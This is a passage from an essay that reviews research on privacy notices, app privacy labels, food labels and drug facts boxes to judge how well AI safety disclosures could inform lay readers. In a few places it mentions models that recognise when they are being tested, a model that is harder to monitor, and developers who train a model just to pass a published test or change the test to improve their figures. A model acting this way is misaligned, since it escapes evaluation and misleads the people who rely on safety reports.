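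Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Bolder is Better*, got a more encouraging result with 2,274 participants. They varied whether an app's notice was behind a link, on a separate screen or built into a screen already in use, and whether the practices it described were friendly or intrusive, then asked people to recall the notice. Short, prominent notices raised awareness, especially when the practices were risky. This is hard to reconcile fully with Korunovska and colleagues' finding that people misremembered the risky policy as a friendlier one, though the two teams used different texts and asked different questions. For an AI safety page, the safer inference is that a prominent statement of a risk is more likely to be remembered, but the developer still has to check what people remember.

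Readers' prior beliefs can also outweigh what a policy says. In an experiment that the University of Chicago Law School article also covers, Strahilevitz and Kugler showed 1,441 Americans excerpts from policies on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated scanning of email. Some read old versions that lawyers had criticised as too vague, and others read newer, explicit ones. Participants appeared to read closely, but the wording made no measurable difference to their answers. Many found the practices highly intrusive and believed they had agreed to them, even after reading a vague version. Strahilevitz attributes this to lay people combining the text with their experience of how companies behave. AI safety pages might influence readers more on unfamiliar subjects such as evaluation awareness, where most have no relevant experience. Readers probably already have opinions on broad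 questions such as whether a well-known company is careful.

### Labels and ratings that helped

Patrick Gage Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and their colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had more success with a different format, a privacy label modelled on the nutrition label on packaged food. Each row of the table is a type of information, such as contact details, and each column is a way the company might use or share it. Each cell shows whether the company does so and whether customers have a choice.

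In a small laboratory study in 2009, people found facts more accurately and quickly with the privacy label than with an ordinary policy. IGERT's *Standardized format for privacy policies*, a summary from an American graduate research programme, describes the same team's larger online study that followed. It compared five formats with 789 participants: the standardised table, a shorter table, a short standardised text, an ordinary full-length policy, and a layered policy, which puts a summary before the full text. The standardised formats improved accuracy and speed, and people enjoyed using them more. Since one of these formats was plain text, the benefit doesn't seem to come only from using a table.

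Summaries also helped readers in other tests. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that people shown the web pages of three large credit card companies correctly answered only a third of questions about costs, and that a page of "six key facts" could almost double comprehension. In a Danish trial with 100 people, a summary box on a shopping site raised the average score from 3.44 to 4.67 out of 5.

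These gains would probably carry over to simple facts about an AI model, such as whether an outside group tested it before release, but they would carry over less well to facts that change each other's meaning. A reader could find GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment scores and its evaluation awareness in separate rows of a table without realising that one affects how to interpret the other. Standardisation also depends on companies having comparable things to report. Retailers can all report whether they sell customers' addresses, but AI developers run different tests and define failure differently.

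Readers who can find a fact may still not act on it. *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues), presented at a workshop in 2007 and published in a journal in 2011, examined what people bought. Participants received a fixed payment, bought goods online with their own credit cards and kept whatever they didn't spend, so choosing a more private but more expensive shop left them with less money. The goods were batteries and sex toys, according to *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (INFORMS, 2011), a press release from the journal's publisher. A search engine listed the shops and showed some participants a privacy rating next to each one.

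Participants who saw the ratings bought from shops with medium or high privacy much more often than those who didn't, and some paid extra to do so. The Behavioural Insights Team warns that this laboratory study had only 48 participants in three groups. With about 16 people per group, a few unusual shoppers could change the result, so the study deserves less weight than Ben-Shahar and Chilton's null result. Still, it shows that a privacy disclosure can affect choices under favourable conditions.

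### Why the results differ

Different tasks explain much of the disagreement. Kelley and colleagues gave people a question and a document to answer it from, so nearly everyone had a reason to read. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents came to complete a survey and had no particular reason to study the notice. The first design measures how well a text works once someone consults it, while the second comes closer to measuring how often people consult it. An AI developer that tests its safety page only by asking people to find facts in it will overestimate how much the page helps ordinary users.

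Timing also matters, though having a decision to make seems to matter more than seeing the text early. The Behavioural Insights Team describes an experiment in which 222 people downloaded fictional programs, some of which contained spyware. Only 17% of those given just the long licence agreement cancelled the installation, compared with 56% of those who saw a short summary beforehand. Among people who saw the summary only after installing, 62% uninstalled. The late warning worked about as well as the early one because people could still undo their choice. A late warning wouldn't help someone who has already told a chatbot about their health or acted on its bad advice.

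Tsai and colleagues' ratings probably worked because shoppers could compare them. To judge a single notice, readers need to know what terms are normal, and most people don't. When they see several ratings together, they can pick the better shop without knowing this. In the terms used earlier, a single notice can do little more than shift average trust, while side-by-side ratings help readers discriminate between shops.

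A privacy rating beside each chatbot in an app store might therefore influence some people's choices, and so might a safety rating. But privacy is a natural tie-breaker between shops that sell similar batteries, while chatbots differ in ability, price and familiarity, and many employees have to use the one their employer bought. Buyers can also prefer more privacy without knowing much about the technology, but nobody has a personal preference for a particular rate of rare failures.

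### Trust in the words "privacy policy"

The evidence so far concerns people who at least see a text, but people can also hold mistaken beliefs about privacy policies without opening one. In *Persistent Misperceptions*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018) examined surveys of Americans from 2003 to 2015 and found persistent misplaced confidence in what a privacy policy does.

Turow's *Let's Retire the Phrase 'Privacy Policy'* quotes a true-or-false statement from a nationally representative phone survey in early 2018, which said that a website with a privacy policy "will not share my information with other websites or companies without my permission". The statement is false, since a policy can announce that the company shares everything. In 2015, Turow and colleagues reported that 65% of Americans did not know it was false. In the 2018 survey, a majority still thought it was true.

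In 2014, the Pew Research Center asked internet users whether posting a privacy policy "ensures that the company keeps confidential all the information it collects on users". According to EPIC's *Internet Privacy Public Opinion* (2014), 52% wrongly answered "true", compared with 57% on a similar question in 2003. The words "ensures" and "all" ought to make Pew's statement easier to reject, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the public had learned anything.

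The 52% is close to what random guessing on a true-or-false question would produce, and the 65% in 2015 includes people who said they didn't know. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence that many people don't know what a privacy policy is than that most people feel protected by one. They also measure only beliefs, and someone may hold the wrong belief without ever giving a company more data because of it.

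Turow's explanation is still plausible. He told Pew Research Center that many people "simply look at the label" and take it to mean that the policy protects their privacy. ACLU of Florida reports that he calls the label deceptive and wants the Federal Trade Commission to require a different one, with "How We Use Your Data" suggested as more accurate. A 2007 study of online banking, cited by the Behavioural Insights Team, found that the presence and presentation of a privacy policy directly affected people's trust in a website.

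If the title does reassure people, the effect cannot improve their judgement when every company has a policy. Suppose two developers both start at 50 points of trust, and the sight of a link to a safety page adds $e$ points to each. Then

$$S = e, \qquad D = (50 + e) - (50 + e) = 0.$$

This is a pure reassurance effect. It can happen without anyone reading the text behind the link, so rewriting that text cannot prevent it. Better writing might even make it worse if an attractive summary draws more attention to the title.

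Now that SB 53 makes safety frameworks compulsory for large developers, a lay reader could easily take "has a safety framework" to mean "is safe". The title "safety overview" invites this mistake more than "system card", which implies little about safety. Where publishing is voluntary and careless developers tend not to bother, a link may still be some evidence that a developer is careful. Stories about dangerous AI may also make readers more suspicious of a safety page than they are of a privacy policy.

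Drawing attention to a risk can have the opposite effect. *Now that you mention it* (Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people disclosed less about themselves when researchers brought up privacy, even if they were told that companies handled it well. A link at the bottom of a page may reassure people who never think about privacy, while a message that raises the subject may make them worry. In both cases, people respond more to the topic than to the company's record. A prominent AI safety notice could likewise make users more careful with both safe and unsafe models.

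### App labels that developers fill in themselves

A privacy rating can mislead even people who understand it perfectly if the information behind it is wrong. The search engine in Tsai and colleagues' study calculated its ratings from machine-readable codes in which websites declared their own practices. Cranor and other colleagues later collected short versions of these codes from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third.

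Apple and Google have since brought privacy labels to a mass audience. Apple added them to the App Store in December 2020, and Google followed with its "Data safety" section in 2022. Both companies rely on a form that the app's developer fills in. Apple asks what types of data the app collects, whether they are linked to the user's identity and whether they are used for tracking, then turns the answers into a label. ACC Docket notes that this requirement covered more than 1.8 million apps. Google asks about collection, sharing and security, and holds developers responsible for the accuracy of their answers. When Apple's labels first appeared, the details page included a notice that Apple had not verified the information.

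In January 2021, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler checked the privacy labels of about two dozen apps and found more than a dozen that were misleading or false. He chose which apps to check, so his results don't give a reliable error rate for the whole store.

In 2022, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford recorded the data sent by a larger set of iPhone apps. About 22% of the apps had a label stating that they collected no data. Roughly 69% of those apps contacted a known tracking company's server when first opened, compared with about 92% of the apps whose labels disclosed some data collection. Contact alone doesn't prove that a label breaks Apple's rules, which exempt some kinds of data. Still, the "no data" label seems to carry some information about which apps are better, but it is a poor guide to what any one app does. A user who took it to mean that an app wouldn't contact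 trackers would have been wrong about two times in three.

In 2023, the Mozilla Foundation compared Google's privacy labels for 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies. It reported discrepancies for nearly 80% of the apps and gave 16 its lowest grade. The comparison couldn't establish whether the label or the policy was wrong, and Google objected that Mozilla had judged labels for single apps against policies covering whole companies. That objection has some force, but because of this difference in scope, a user who read both would struggle to know what the app did.

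Privacy labels can be wrong even when developers are honest. In 2022, Tianshi Li and colleagues interviewed 12 iPhone app developers and watched them fill in Apple's privacy label form. Developers misread Apple's definitions and didn't always know what data the third-party code in their apps collected. The same year, Shikun Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users without technical backgrounds, who found the labels' structure confusing and some of the terms unfamiliar. They also struggled to connect a label with the settings that control what an app can access. Interview studies this small can identify misunderstandings but can't measure how common they are.

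Disclosers can also influence readers through wording, even when every fact is correct. *Format vs. Content* reports an experiment in which people were less likely to share information when a notice asked whether to prohibit disclosure than when it asked whether to allow it. The effect was small when the real privacy risk was low and larger when it was high. Waldman (2018) likewise found that the design of a notice can steer people into risky choices. If this also holds for AI, wording will influence readers most when developers describe the greatest risks, which they have the strongest reason to make sound less worrying.

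Apple has made the labels somewhat easier to fill in correctly. Since 2024 it has required the makers of some widely used third-party code to supply a file describing the data their code collects, and developers can use these files when they complete the form. Apple still relies on developers' own declarations. In November 2026, AppleInsider's *Apps with dating & location sharing features must be disclosed* (2026) reported that Apple was asking developers to declare whether their apps offer location sharing, dating or romantic interactions.

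Penalties for false labels are hard to find. Regilators have acted on another part of Apple's system, the prompts that ask users for permission to collect data. Chen (2026), in *Apple is forced to stop favoring its own apps in personal data*, reports that a German competition authority found these prompts favoured Apple's own apps over other companies'. Fixing this wouldn't make any label more accurate. A false label could count as deceptive under American consumer protection law, but there are more than a million labels, so a careless developer has little reason to expect a lawsuit.

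The problem of self-reported labels applies to AI safety pages more directly than anything else in the privacy research, because developers write those pages too. Some AI safety claims are harder to check than privacy labels, because nobody outside the company can repeat a test on a version of the model that it never released. Kollnig and colleagues found the discrepancies in app labels by recording the data that apps sent from a phone, which anyone with the right equipment can do. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so regulators and journalists can examine each company's claims individually.

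## Nutrition labels and health claims on food

Food labels avoid the worst problem of app privacy labels, because a laboratory can measure the sugar and salt in a packet and catch a manufacturer that lies. They therefore better show what a short disclosure can achieve when it is mostly accurate. Shoppers also see them while choosing between similar products, which is when a disclosure is most likely to help.

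### Three designs for the same facts

The most familiar design is a table of numbers, such as the Nutrition Facts panel that American law has required on most packaged food since the 1990s. The table suits someone with a particular need, such as a low-salt diet, but it leaves readers to weigh the numbers themselves. To compare two ready meals, a shopper has to check that the serving sizes match and decide whether less salt makes up for more saturated fat.

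Nutri-Score, a French label that some European manufacturers use voluntarily, does the weighing in advance and grades food from A to E. It adapts a scoring system from Britain's Food Standards Agency (FSA), which Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, describe. A food gets 0 to 10 points for each of four unfavourable components and loses up to 5 for each of three favourable ones:

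$$\text{score} = (\text{energy} + \text{sugars} + \text{saturated fat} + \text{sodium}) - (\text{fruit and vegetables} + \text{fibre} + \text{protein})$$

The result runs from −15 (best) to 40 (worst). Shoppers only have to compare letters, but they then accept the designers' view of how much fibre offsets how much salt. A pizza with 8 points for saturated fat and 2 for sodium gets the same letter as an otherwise identical one with those points reversed, although someone with high blood pressure should probably choose the first.

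Since 2016, Chile has required packaged foods with added sugar, sodium or saturated fat to carry a black octagon on the front for each limit they exceed on sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. Products within every limit carry none, so shoppers only have to notice the octagons. *The Food Supply Prior to the Implementation of the Chilean Law* (Kanter, Reyes and colleagues, 2018) gives the final limit for sugar in solid food as 10 grams per 100 grams. A sweetened cereal with 11 grams gets the same sugar octagon as one with 40, while one with 9 gets none. The label therefore doesn't show how far a product is above or below the limit. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds have the same weakness, since a model that has just crossed one gets the same description as a model far beyond it.

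### The French supermarket trial

In 2016 the French health authorities asked Dubois and colleagues to help them choose an official label from four candidates. Nutri-Score and SENS each gave the food an overall grade. Nutri-Couleurs coloured the amount of each nutrient red, amber or green, like the British traffic-light label, a design that others have since borrowed for AI products. Nutri-Repère showed each nutrient as a blue bar.

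The researchers randomly assigned ten supermarkets to each label and 20 to a control group with no new label. Over ten weeks, assistants stuck 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products, which were fresh prepared foods, pastries, breads and canned meals. The researchers used loyalty-card records to compare each customer's purchases in the last six weeks of the trial with those in the same weeks of 2015, then subtracted the change in the control supermarkets. This removed the effects of customers' settled habits and of any trend that affected every supermarket.

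Nutri-Score did best. It increased purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14%, but had no reliable effect on purchases of the rest. The average basket of labelled food improved by only 0.142 points on the FSA scale, or 2.5%. Neither this effect nor that of any other label was statistically significant at the 5% level. The total number of purchases didn't change significantly either, so there is no clear sign that the shelf labels reassured people into buying more food overall.

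The labels had much larger effects in an earlier laboratory experiment by Crosetto and colleagues. Participants chose food for their households from a paper catalogue, first without labels and then with them, and had to buy some of what they chose. Nutri-Score improved their baskets by 2.65 points, nearly 19 times as much as in the supermarkets. Across the four labels, the laboratory effects were 17 times larger on average. Dubois and colleagues suggest that this was because the laboratory participants had seen the same catalogue without labels minutes earlier, every product had a label, and participants knew that researchers were watching. A typical online test of an AI safety summary would share these conditions.

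The gap matters for policy because researchers had already used the laboratory figures to estimate that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,700 deaths a year in France. However, Nutri-Score ranked first and Nutri-Couleurs second in both studies. A laboratory test may therefore be a reasonable way to choose between two versions of a text even if it badly exaggerates the effect of each, though four labels are too few to be sure.

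The researchers also interviewed shoppers in 20 of the shops before and during the trial, and asked them to rank three foods by nutritional quality. Shoppers used the table on the back of the packet to do this before the labels arrived, and those in the test shops used the new labels afterwards.

| Label | Correct ranking before | Correct ranking during | Change in basket score (lower is healthier) |
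|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 55% | 52% | n/a |
| Nutri-Score | 56% | 89% | −0.142 |
| SENS | 65% | 79% | −0.062 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | 61% | 28% | −0.115 |
| Nutri-Repère | 61% | 21% | −0.024 |

Someone who ranked three foods at random would be right one time in six, or 17%, so shoppers with Nutri-Repère did little better than chance. Nutri-Score's 89% is impressive but slightly circular, because the researchers picked the foods using the FSA score, from which Nutri-Score's letters derive. Shoppers could get the right answer by putting the letters in order, without understanding nutrition. Being able to read the label may be all a shopper needs, provided the score is sound.

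How well shoppers understood a label was a poor guide to what they bought. Nutri-Score raised correct rankings of foods by 36 percentage points relative to the control shops, but purchases hardly changed. Nutri-Couleurs made people much worse at ranking foods, yet it came second on purchases, although the differences in basket score between the labels were too small to be reliable. Part of the explanation is that many shoppers didn't notice the labels. Only 48% of shoppers in the Nutri-Score shops said they had noticed labels on the products, even though the shops had signs and leaflets about them.

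Labels also work only if the products differ in quality. Nutri-Score had its largest effect on fresh prepared foods, where quality varied most, and none on bread, where it varied least. Similarly, readers gain little from comparing safety disclosures if the available developers are about equally safe.

Manufacturers could refuse to take part in the trial, and those with poor products had the most reason to refuse. Shoppers didn't avoid the unlabelled products, so they apparently didn't treat a missing label as a warning sign. A careless AI developer that publishes no safety disclosures might likewise lose few customers.

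### Chile's warnings

Chile's law applied to the whole country at once, so researchers had no control group. Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, followed the purchases of 2,844 urban households from July 2013 to June 2019. They projected the trend from the three years before the law and compared it with what households bought after stricter limits took effect in July 2018.

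Households bought 37% less sugar and 23% fewer calories from products over the legal limits than projected. Calories from these products fell by about 52 per person per day, but households bought 15 more from other products, so total calories fell by 36, or about 8%. Total sugar fell by 20%.

These figures depend heavily on the projection. When Taillie and colleagues used 18 months of earlier data instead of 36, the fall in calories from food was no longer statistically significant, and the fall in calories from drinks was smaller but still clear. Other estimates are lower. *Estimating the dietary and health impact of implementing front-of-pack nutrition labeling* models a Canadian label using an earlier evaluation, which found that total sugar purchases fell by 10% in the law's first phase, compared with 18% in the 2024 study. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*,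 put the overall reductions at 9% for sugar and 6% for calories. Chileans' purchases very probably became healthier, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

The octagons alone don't explain the change in purchases. The same law banned schools from selling products over the limits and stopped companies marketing them to children. From July 2018 it also banned daytime television advertisements for them, and television advertisements for such products fell by 63%. Because these measures covered the same products and started at about the same time, data on total purchases can't separate their effects. Manufacturers were also changing their recipes, so a household could buy less sugar while choosing the same brands.

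The better evidence that the octagons themselves had an effect is which products lost customers. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied breakfast cereals and found that shoppers moved from labelled to unlabelled products, mostly away from ones they had wrongly believed to be healthy. New information would produce this pattern, while a school ban would not obviously do so. The finding also comes unusually close to demonstrating better calibration, since demand fell most where trust had been most misplaced. People learn little from an octagon on a chocolate bar because they already know chocolate is unhealthy. An AI disclosure would similarly do most good where lay readers hold a specific false belief, for example that a chatbot will always mention when it couldn't open a file.

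### Disclosure that works through producers

A recipe change reaches everyone who buys the product, including people who never look at the label. Suppose that 5% of shoppers use a label and cut their sugar by 20%, while manufacturers respond to it by taking 9% of the sugar out of every product. The shoppers' choices alone would reduce total sugar by 1%. Together with the new recipes, the reduction is

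$$1 - (1 - 0.09)(1 - 0.05 \times 0.20) \approx 9.9\%.$$

These percentages are made up for illustration.

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) is the best-known attempt to separate labelling's effects on consumers from its effects on producers. It pooled 60 studies and found that labelling reduced consumers' intake of energy by 6.6% and total fat by 10.6%, and increased their intake of vegetables by 13.5%, with no significant effect on saturated fat or whole grains. Labelling also led producers to reduce the sodium in their products by 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%, with no significant change in calories, saturated fat or fibre.

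The trans fat figure is striking but comes from only three studies, and the sodium figure comes from four. Besides labels, manufacturers faced lawsuits, bad publicity and local bans over trans fat. Research on producers is also geographically narrow. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* reviewed 39 studies, more than half of which looked at Australia and New Zealand.

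Chile provides further evidence that producers respond. *A snapshot of cancer in Chile II* reports that the share of products high in sugar fell from 80% to 60% in a group of categories including drinks and breakfast cereals. The 2023 cereal study by Barahona and colleagues found that manufacturers' responses increased the labels' benefit to consumers.

Producers won't respond to a disclosure unless they expect someone to react to it, who might be a minority of attentive shoppers, a journalist, a retailer or a regulator. The most hopeful argument for AI safety disclosures that few lay people read is that they could influence developers in the same way, but this depends on two conditions that food meets more easily than AI.

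Producers need comparable measures. A gram of sugar is the same for every manufacturer, so one with a bad figure can't blame the test. AI developers have no common measure, so a developer can improve its published figure by changing the test instead of the model.

They also need products that they can improve. In Chile, after the stricter limits took effect, total calories from drinks fell by about 25% and those from food by about 4%. Taillie and colleagues point out that manufacturers can replace sugar with sweeteners more easily in a drink than in a cake, although shoppers can also switch to water. Some faults in AI models are easy to fix once someone finds them. For example, OpenAI supplied SecureBio with a version that refused requests the earlier one had answered. Developers have no similarly simple fix for a model that recognises when it is being tested.

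Even when both conditions hold, producers tend to improve whatever the label measures and stop when further improvement wouldn't change the label. Barahona and colleagues found that Chilean products bunched at the legal limits. The Chilean law had no warning octagon for sweeteners, and purchases of sweeteners in drinks rose after it. American manufacturers may declare zero trans fat if a serving contains less than half a gram, so someone who eats several servings can get a meaningful amount from food labelled as having none. An AI developer could similarly train a model until it just passes a published test, while hardly reducing the danger the test was meant to measure.

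### Favourable claims and the halo effect

Manufacturers also put their own messages on the front of the packet, and these favour the product. *The Impact of Health Claims on Consumer Search and Product Evaluation Outcomes* (Roe, Levy and Derby, 1999) used data from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) experiment in which shoppers in malls examined food packages with and without health claims. When a package carried a claim, people were more likely to look only at the front and skip the nutrition table. They also rated the product more highly overall and credited it with qualities the claim didn't mention, which psychologists call a halo effect.

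The participants weren't spending their own money, and the French trial suggests that effects in a real shop could be much smaller. Stopping at a health claim also isn't always a mistake, because American rules bar these claims on foods with too much saturated fat or sodium, so a claim gives shoppers some information about the rest of the product. But no rule sets a standard that a model must meet before its developer calls it "aligned". Someone who reads only that GPT-6 Astra is the world's most aligned model will not learn that OpenAI also found it harder to monitor.

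Regulators can make a halo less misleading by restricting which foods may carry the favourable word. Nordqvist (2026), in *FDA's updated healthy claim gives food brands a reason to review packaging*, reports that American companies have until 25 February 2028 to meet a new definition of "healthy", which takes account of the food groups in a product and limits saturated fat, sodium and added sugars. People who read only that word will then misjudge foods less often.

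Another approach is to state how strong the evidence for a claim is. After a court ruled in 1999 that the FDA had to consider disclaimers before banning weakly supported health claims, the agency began allowing such claims with disclaimers and considered grading the evidence with letters. Two FDA researchers, Derby and Levy (2005), tested both methods in *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts of Health Claims*. Disclaimers in words alone didn't reliably convey how strong the evidence was. Letter grades conveyed it better, but also changed people's opinions of the product in ways the FDA hadn't intended.

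*Consumer Perceptions of Graded, Graphic and Text Label Presentations for Qualified Health Claims* (Kapsak et al., 2008) reports a related confusion. People had trouble telling four levels of evidence apart, and they treated the level of evidence as a sign of the product's quality and safety. A low grade means that scientists are unsure whether, say, a nutrient prevents a disease, and the food may still be safe and of good quality.

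This is a problem for judging readers' trust by whether they believe well-supported claims more than poorly supported ones. If a developer wrote that it had only weak evidence that its model couldn't help weapon makers, some readers might conclude that the model is dangerous, and others that it merely performs poorly. A test of the disclosure would have to measure separately how strong readers think the evidence is and how great they think the danger is.

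### The FDA's front-of-package rule in 2026

The United States still does not require a nutrition label on the front of food packages. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a small box that rates saturated fat, sodium and added sugars as low, medium or high. The sample in Food Engineering's *FDA Could Finalize Front-of-Pack Nutrition Label Rule in Spring 2026* shows 18% of the daily amount of saturated fat ("Med"), 37% of sodium ("High") and 5% of added sugars ("Low"). Shoppers would not have to interpret the percentages, but they would still have to decide whether high sodium outweighs low sugar.

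Evidence for the FDA's proposed label is weak. *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases* reports a randomised trial with 5,636 American adults. The proposed label led to no healthier purchases than labels that mention only a food's good points. Labels that rated foods on a scale from least to most healthy led to healthier purchases than either. The purchases were simulated, so the advantage may not be as large in a supermarket, but the result fits with Nutri-Score's success in France.

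Warnings might do better still. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, which combines 134 studies, estimates that nutrient warnings multiply the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, compared with 1.5 for traffic lights. If half of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, about 78% would do so with a warning and 60% with traffic lights. Given the results of the French trial, the effects in shops are probably smaller.

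The FDA has repeatedly put off a decision. Hogan Lovells' *OMB Releases Spring 2025 Unified Agenda of Regulatory Actions* lists May 2026 as the target for a final rule. Covington's *FDA Releases Its Human Foods Program 2026 Priority Deliverables and Guidance Agenda* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the agency was still preparing options, and that it described public comments as supportive of a label but divided over its content and design. Keller and Heckman (2026) reported that by March the agency's leaders were hinting they might reconsider. According to Morrison Foerster's *Summer So Far* (2026), the rule nevertheless remained on the government's agenda for the year.

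Attention has moved to ultra-processed food, for which the government proposed a definition on 2 December 2026. Crawford had reported in June, in *Kennedy signals new course for food labels as FDA nears definition* (2026), that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, expected the definition to change front-of-package labels. When reporters asked him about labelling at the December launch, he pointed to the existing labelling proposal. Susan Mayne, a former FDA official, writes in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* (2026) that she knows of no reason why the FDA couldn't have finished that rule first.

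Mayne also doubts that the government could force companies to print "ultra-processed" on their products. American courts treat such a requirement as compelled speech, which needs strong justification under the First Amendment, and she thinks the science linking individual ultra-processed foods to disease is too weak to provide it. A compulsory warning on AI models would face the same constitutional objection, and for catastrophic risks the government would have no record of past harm to cite.

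## Drug labels and patient leaflets

A drug label can describe what happened to people who took the drug, while a food label only lists what is in the packet. Before selling a new prescription drug, a company must test it on patients, usually comparing them with a second group who unknowingly take a placebo (a dummy pill). The difference between the groups is the best available estimate of the drug's effects. AI developers have no comparable evidence for most of the risks they describe, so research on drug labels shows how well lay readers do when the evidence behind a disclosure is unusually good.

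In rules from 1938, American regulators expected companies to write drug labels in medical terms "not likely to be understood by the ordinary individual" (quoted in Schwartz and Woloshin, *The Drug Facts Box*, 2013). Patients now receive much more information, but it covers side effects better than benefits. American pharmacists hand out medication guides with drugs that carry serious risks, and these guides list side effects without describing how well the drug works. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) finds that European leaflets also lack information on benefits and on how uncertain those benefits are.

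### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two researchers at Dartmouth College, designed the drug facts box to fill this gap. It is a one-page summary of a drug for a single use, built around a table of how often good and bad outcomes occurred with the drug and without it. Most of the figures come from the FDA's own reviews, which are public but typically hundreds of pages long. (The box is different from the similarly named "Drug Facts" label on American nonprescription medicines, which has no such table.)

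One of their examples is Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors sometimes add when an antidepressant alone hasn't worked. In two identical six-week trials, patients who were already on an antidepressant added either Abilify or a placebo. The row for akathisia, a severe restlessness that makes it hard to keep still, comes out like this:

| | With Abilify | With placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
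| Akathisia | 25% | 4% | 21 percentage points |

So Abilify caused akathisia in about 21 of every 100 patients. Without the placebo column, a reader would attribute all 25 cases to the drug. The box also shows that 11 more patients in every 100 had a clinically important improvement in their depression on Abilify than on placebo. Readers can weigh the two numbers and may reasonably reach different decisions, depending on how much they fear restlessness and how badly they want relief. The medication guide lists akathisia among milder effects such as headache and gives no numbers, and the journal articles on the same trials described the drug as "well tolerated".

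The table gives absolute risks because relative ones tend to exaggerate. An advertisement for Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, promised to cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". The risk over four years was 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it. (Schwartz and Woloshin's text accidentally swaps "with" and "without".) The relative reduction is

$$\frac{2.8 - 1.5}{2.8} \approx 46\%,$$

but the absolute reduction is only 1.3 percentage points, which means that about 77 people would have to take Lipitor for four years to prevent one stroke. Someone who reads that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol has the same problem as the reader of the Lipitor advertisement, and needs to know how many flags the older model received.

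Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch tested the box in two randomised trials published in 2009. Participants were aged 35 to 70 and answered by post. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, everyone received printed advertisements for two drugs, with either the conventional small-print "brief summary" or a drug facts box in its place. The drugs had invented names, but Dartmouth Medicine's *Web Extras* confirms that the data were real.

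In the first trial, 231 people compared two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better. Of those given the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those given the usual small print. Dartmouth Medicine reports a wider gap in comprehension, with 70% of the box group and 8% of the control group recognising that the better drug was "a lot more effective". If the two groups were about the same size, the difference of 37 percentage points in choices is very unlikely to be due to chance.

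The second trial tested whether 219 people could judge how much a statin (a cholesterol drug) and a blood thinner help patients. Among those shown the box, 72% correctly identified how much the statin reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the control group. In the control group, 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These trials come closer to measuring calibration than almost anything in the research on privacy or food. The heartburn trial measured discrimination by recording whether people chose the better drug. The heart trial measured whether people's beliefs matched a known rate. Lay people did both tasks well once they had the right numbers, so developers can't fairly argue that the public can't use quantitative safety information.

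The trials are less informative about why the box worked. The small print didn't contain the benefit data, so the control group could hardly have got the answers right. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that most studies of fact boxes lacked a control text with the same content, so their results can't separate the effect of the table from that of the extra facts. A developer that copied the layout but left out the failure rates might gain very little. According to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, a German guideline on health information found only two small trials that compared fact boxes with other formats, and made no clear recommendation. Schwartz and Woloshin were also shareholders in Informulary, a company they had founded to produce the boxes.

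Other evidence supports including the comparison column and showing benefits alongside harms. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* reports a randomised test of new leaflet formats, some based on the drug facts box. The new formats made it easier to see which symptoms the drug caused. Wang and colleagues describe a study of mock advertisements that gave prominent figures for severe side effects. Viewers rightly judged the drug to be riskier, but also less effective. This is the reverse of the halo effect from food packets, and a reader who learns about one alarming AI test may similarly conclude that the model is bad at everything.

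### What people think approval means

Many people assume that the FDA has already judged drugs for them. *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* (Henry, 2011) describes a national internet trial of 2,944 American adults that Schwartz and Woloshin published in 2011. In the trial, 39% of participants believed that the agency approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

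To get a drug approved, a company normally has to show a statistically significant benefit in a well-controlled trial, and the FDA also weighs benefits against risks. But the agency has never required companies to show a benefit of any particular size or to compare a new drug with the best existing one. The FDA approves many drugs based on surrogate outcomes, which are measurements such as cholesterol level or tumour size that stand in for what patients care about. Wang and colleagues report that fewer than a third of the new cancer drugs the FDA approved between 2006 and 2023 had evidence that they helped patients live longer. Doctors tend to overestimate how strong the evidence behind an approval is.

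The same trial tested whether a short explanation would help. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to prevent heart attacks and the other shown only to lower cholesterol. They also chose between two equally effective heartburn drugs, one new and the other with a longer record. Some participants first read that a change in a surrogate outcome doesn't always make patients healthier, and that it can take years to discover whether a new drug is safe.

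| Choice | No explanation | Brief explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug that prevented heart attacks | 59% | 71% |
| Older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% |

One version of the explanation also advised people which drug to ask for, but explanations without this advice worked just as well (*Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, Global Family Doctor).

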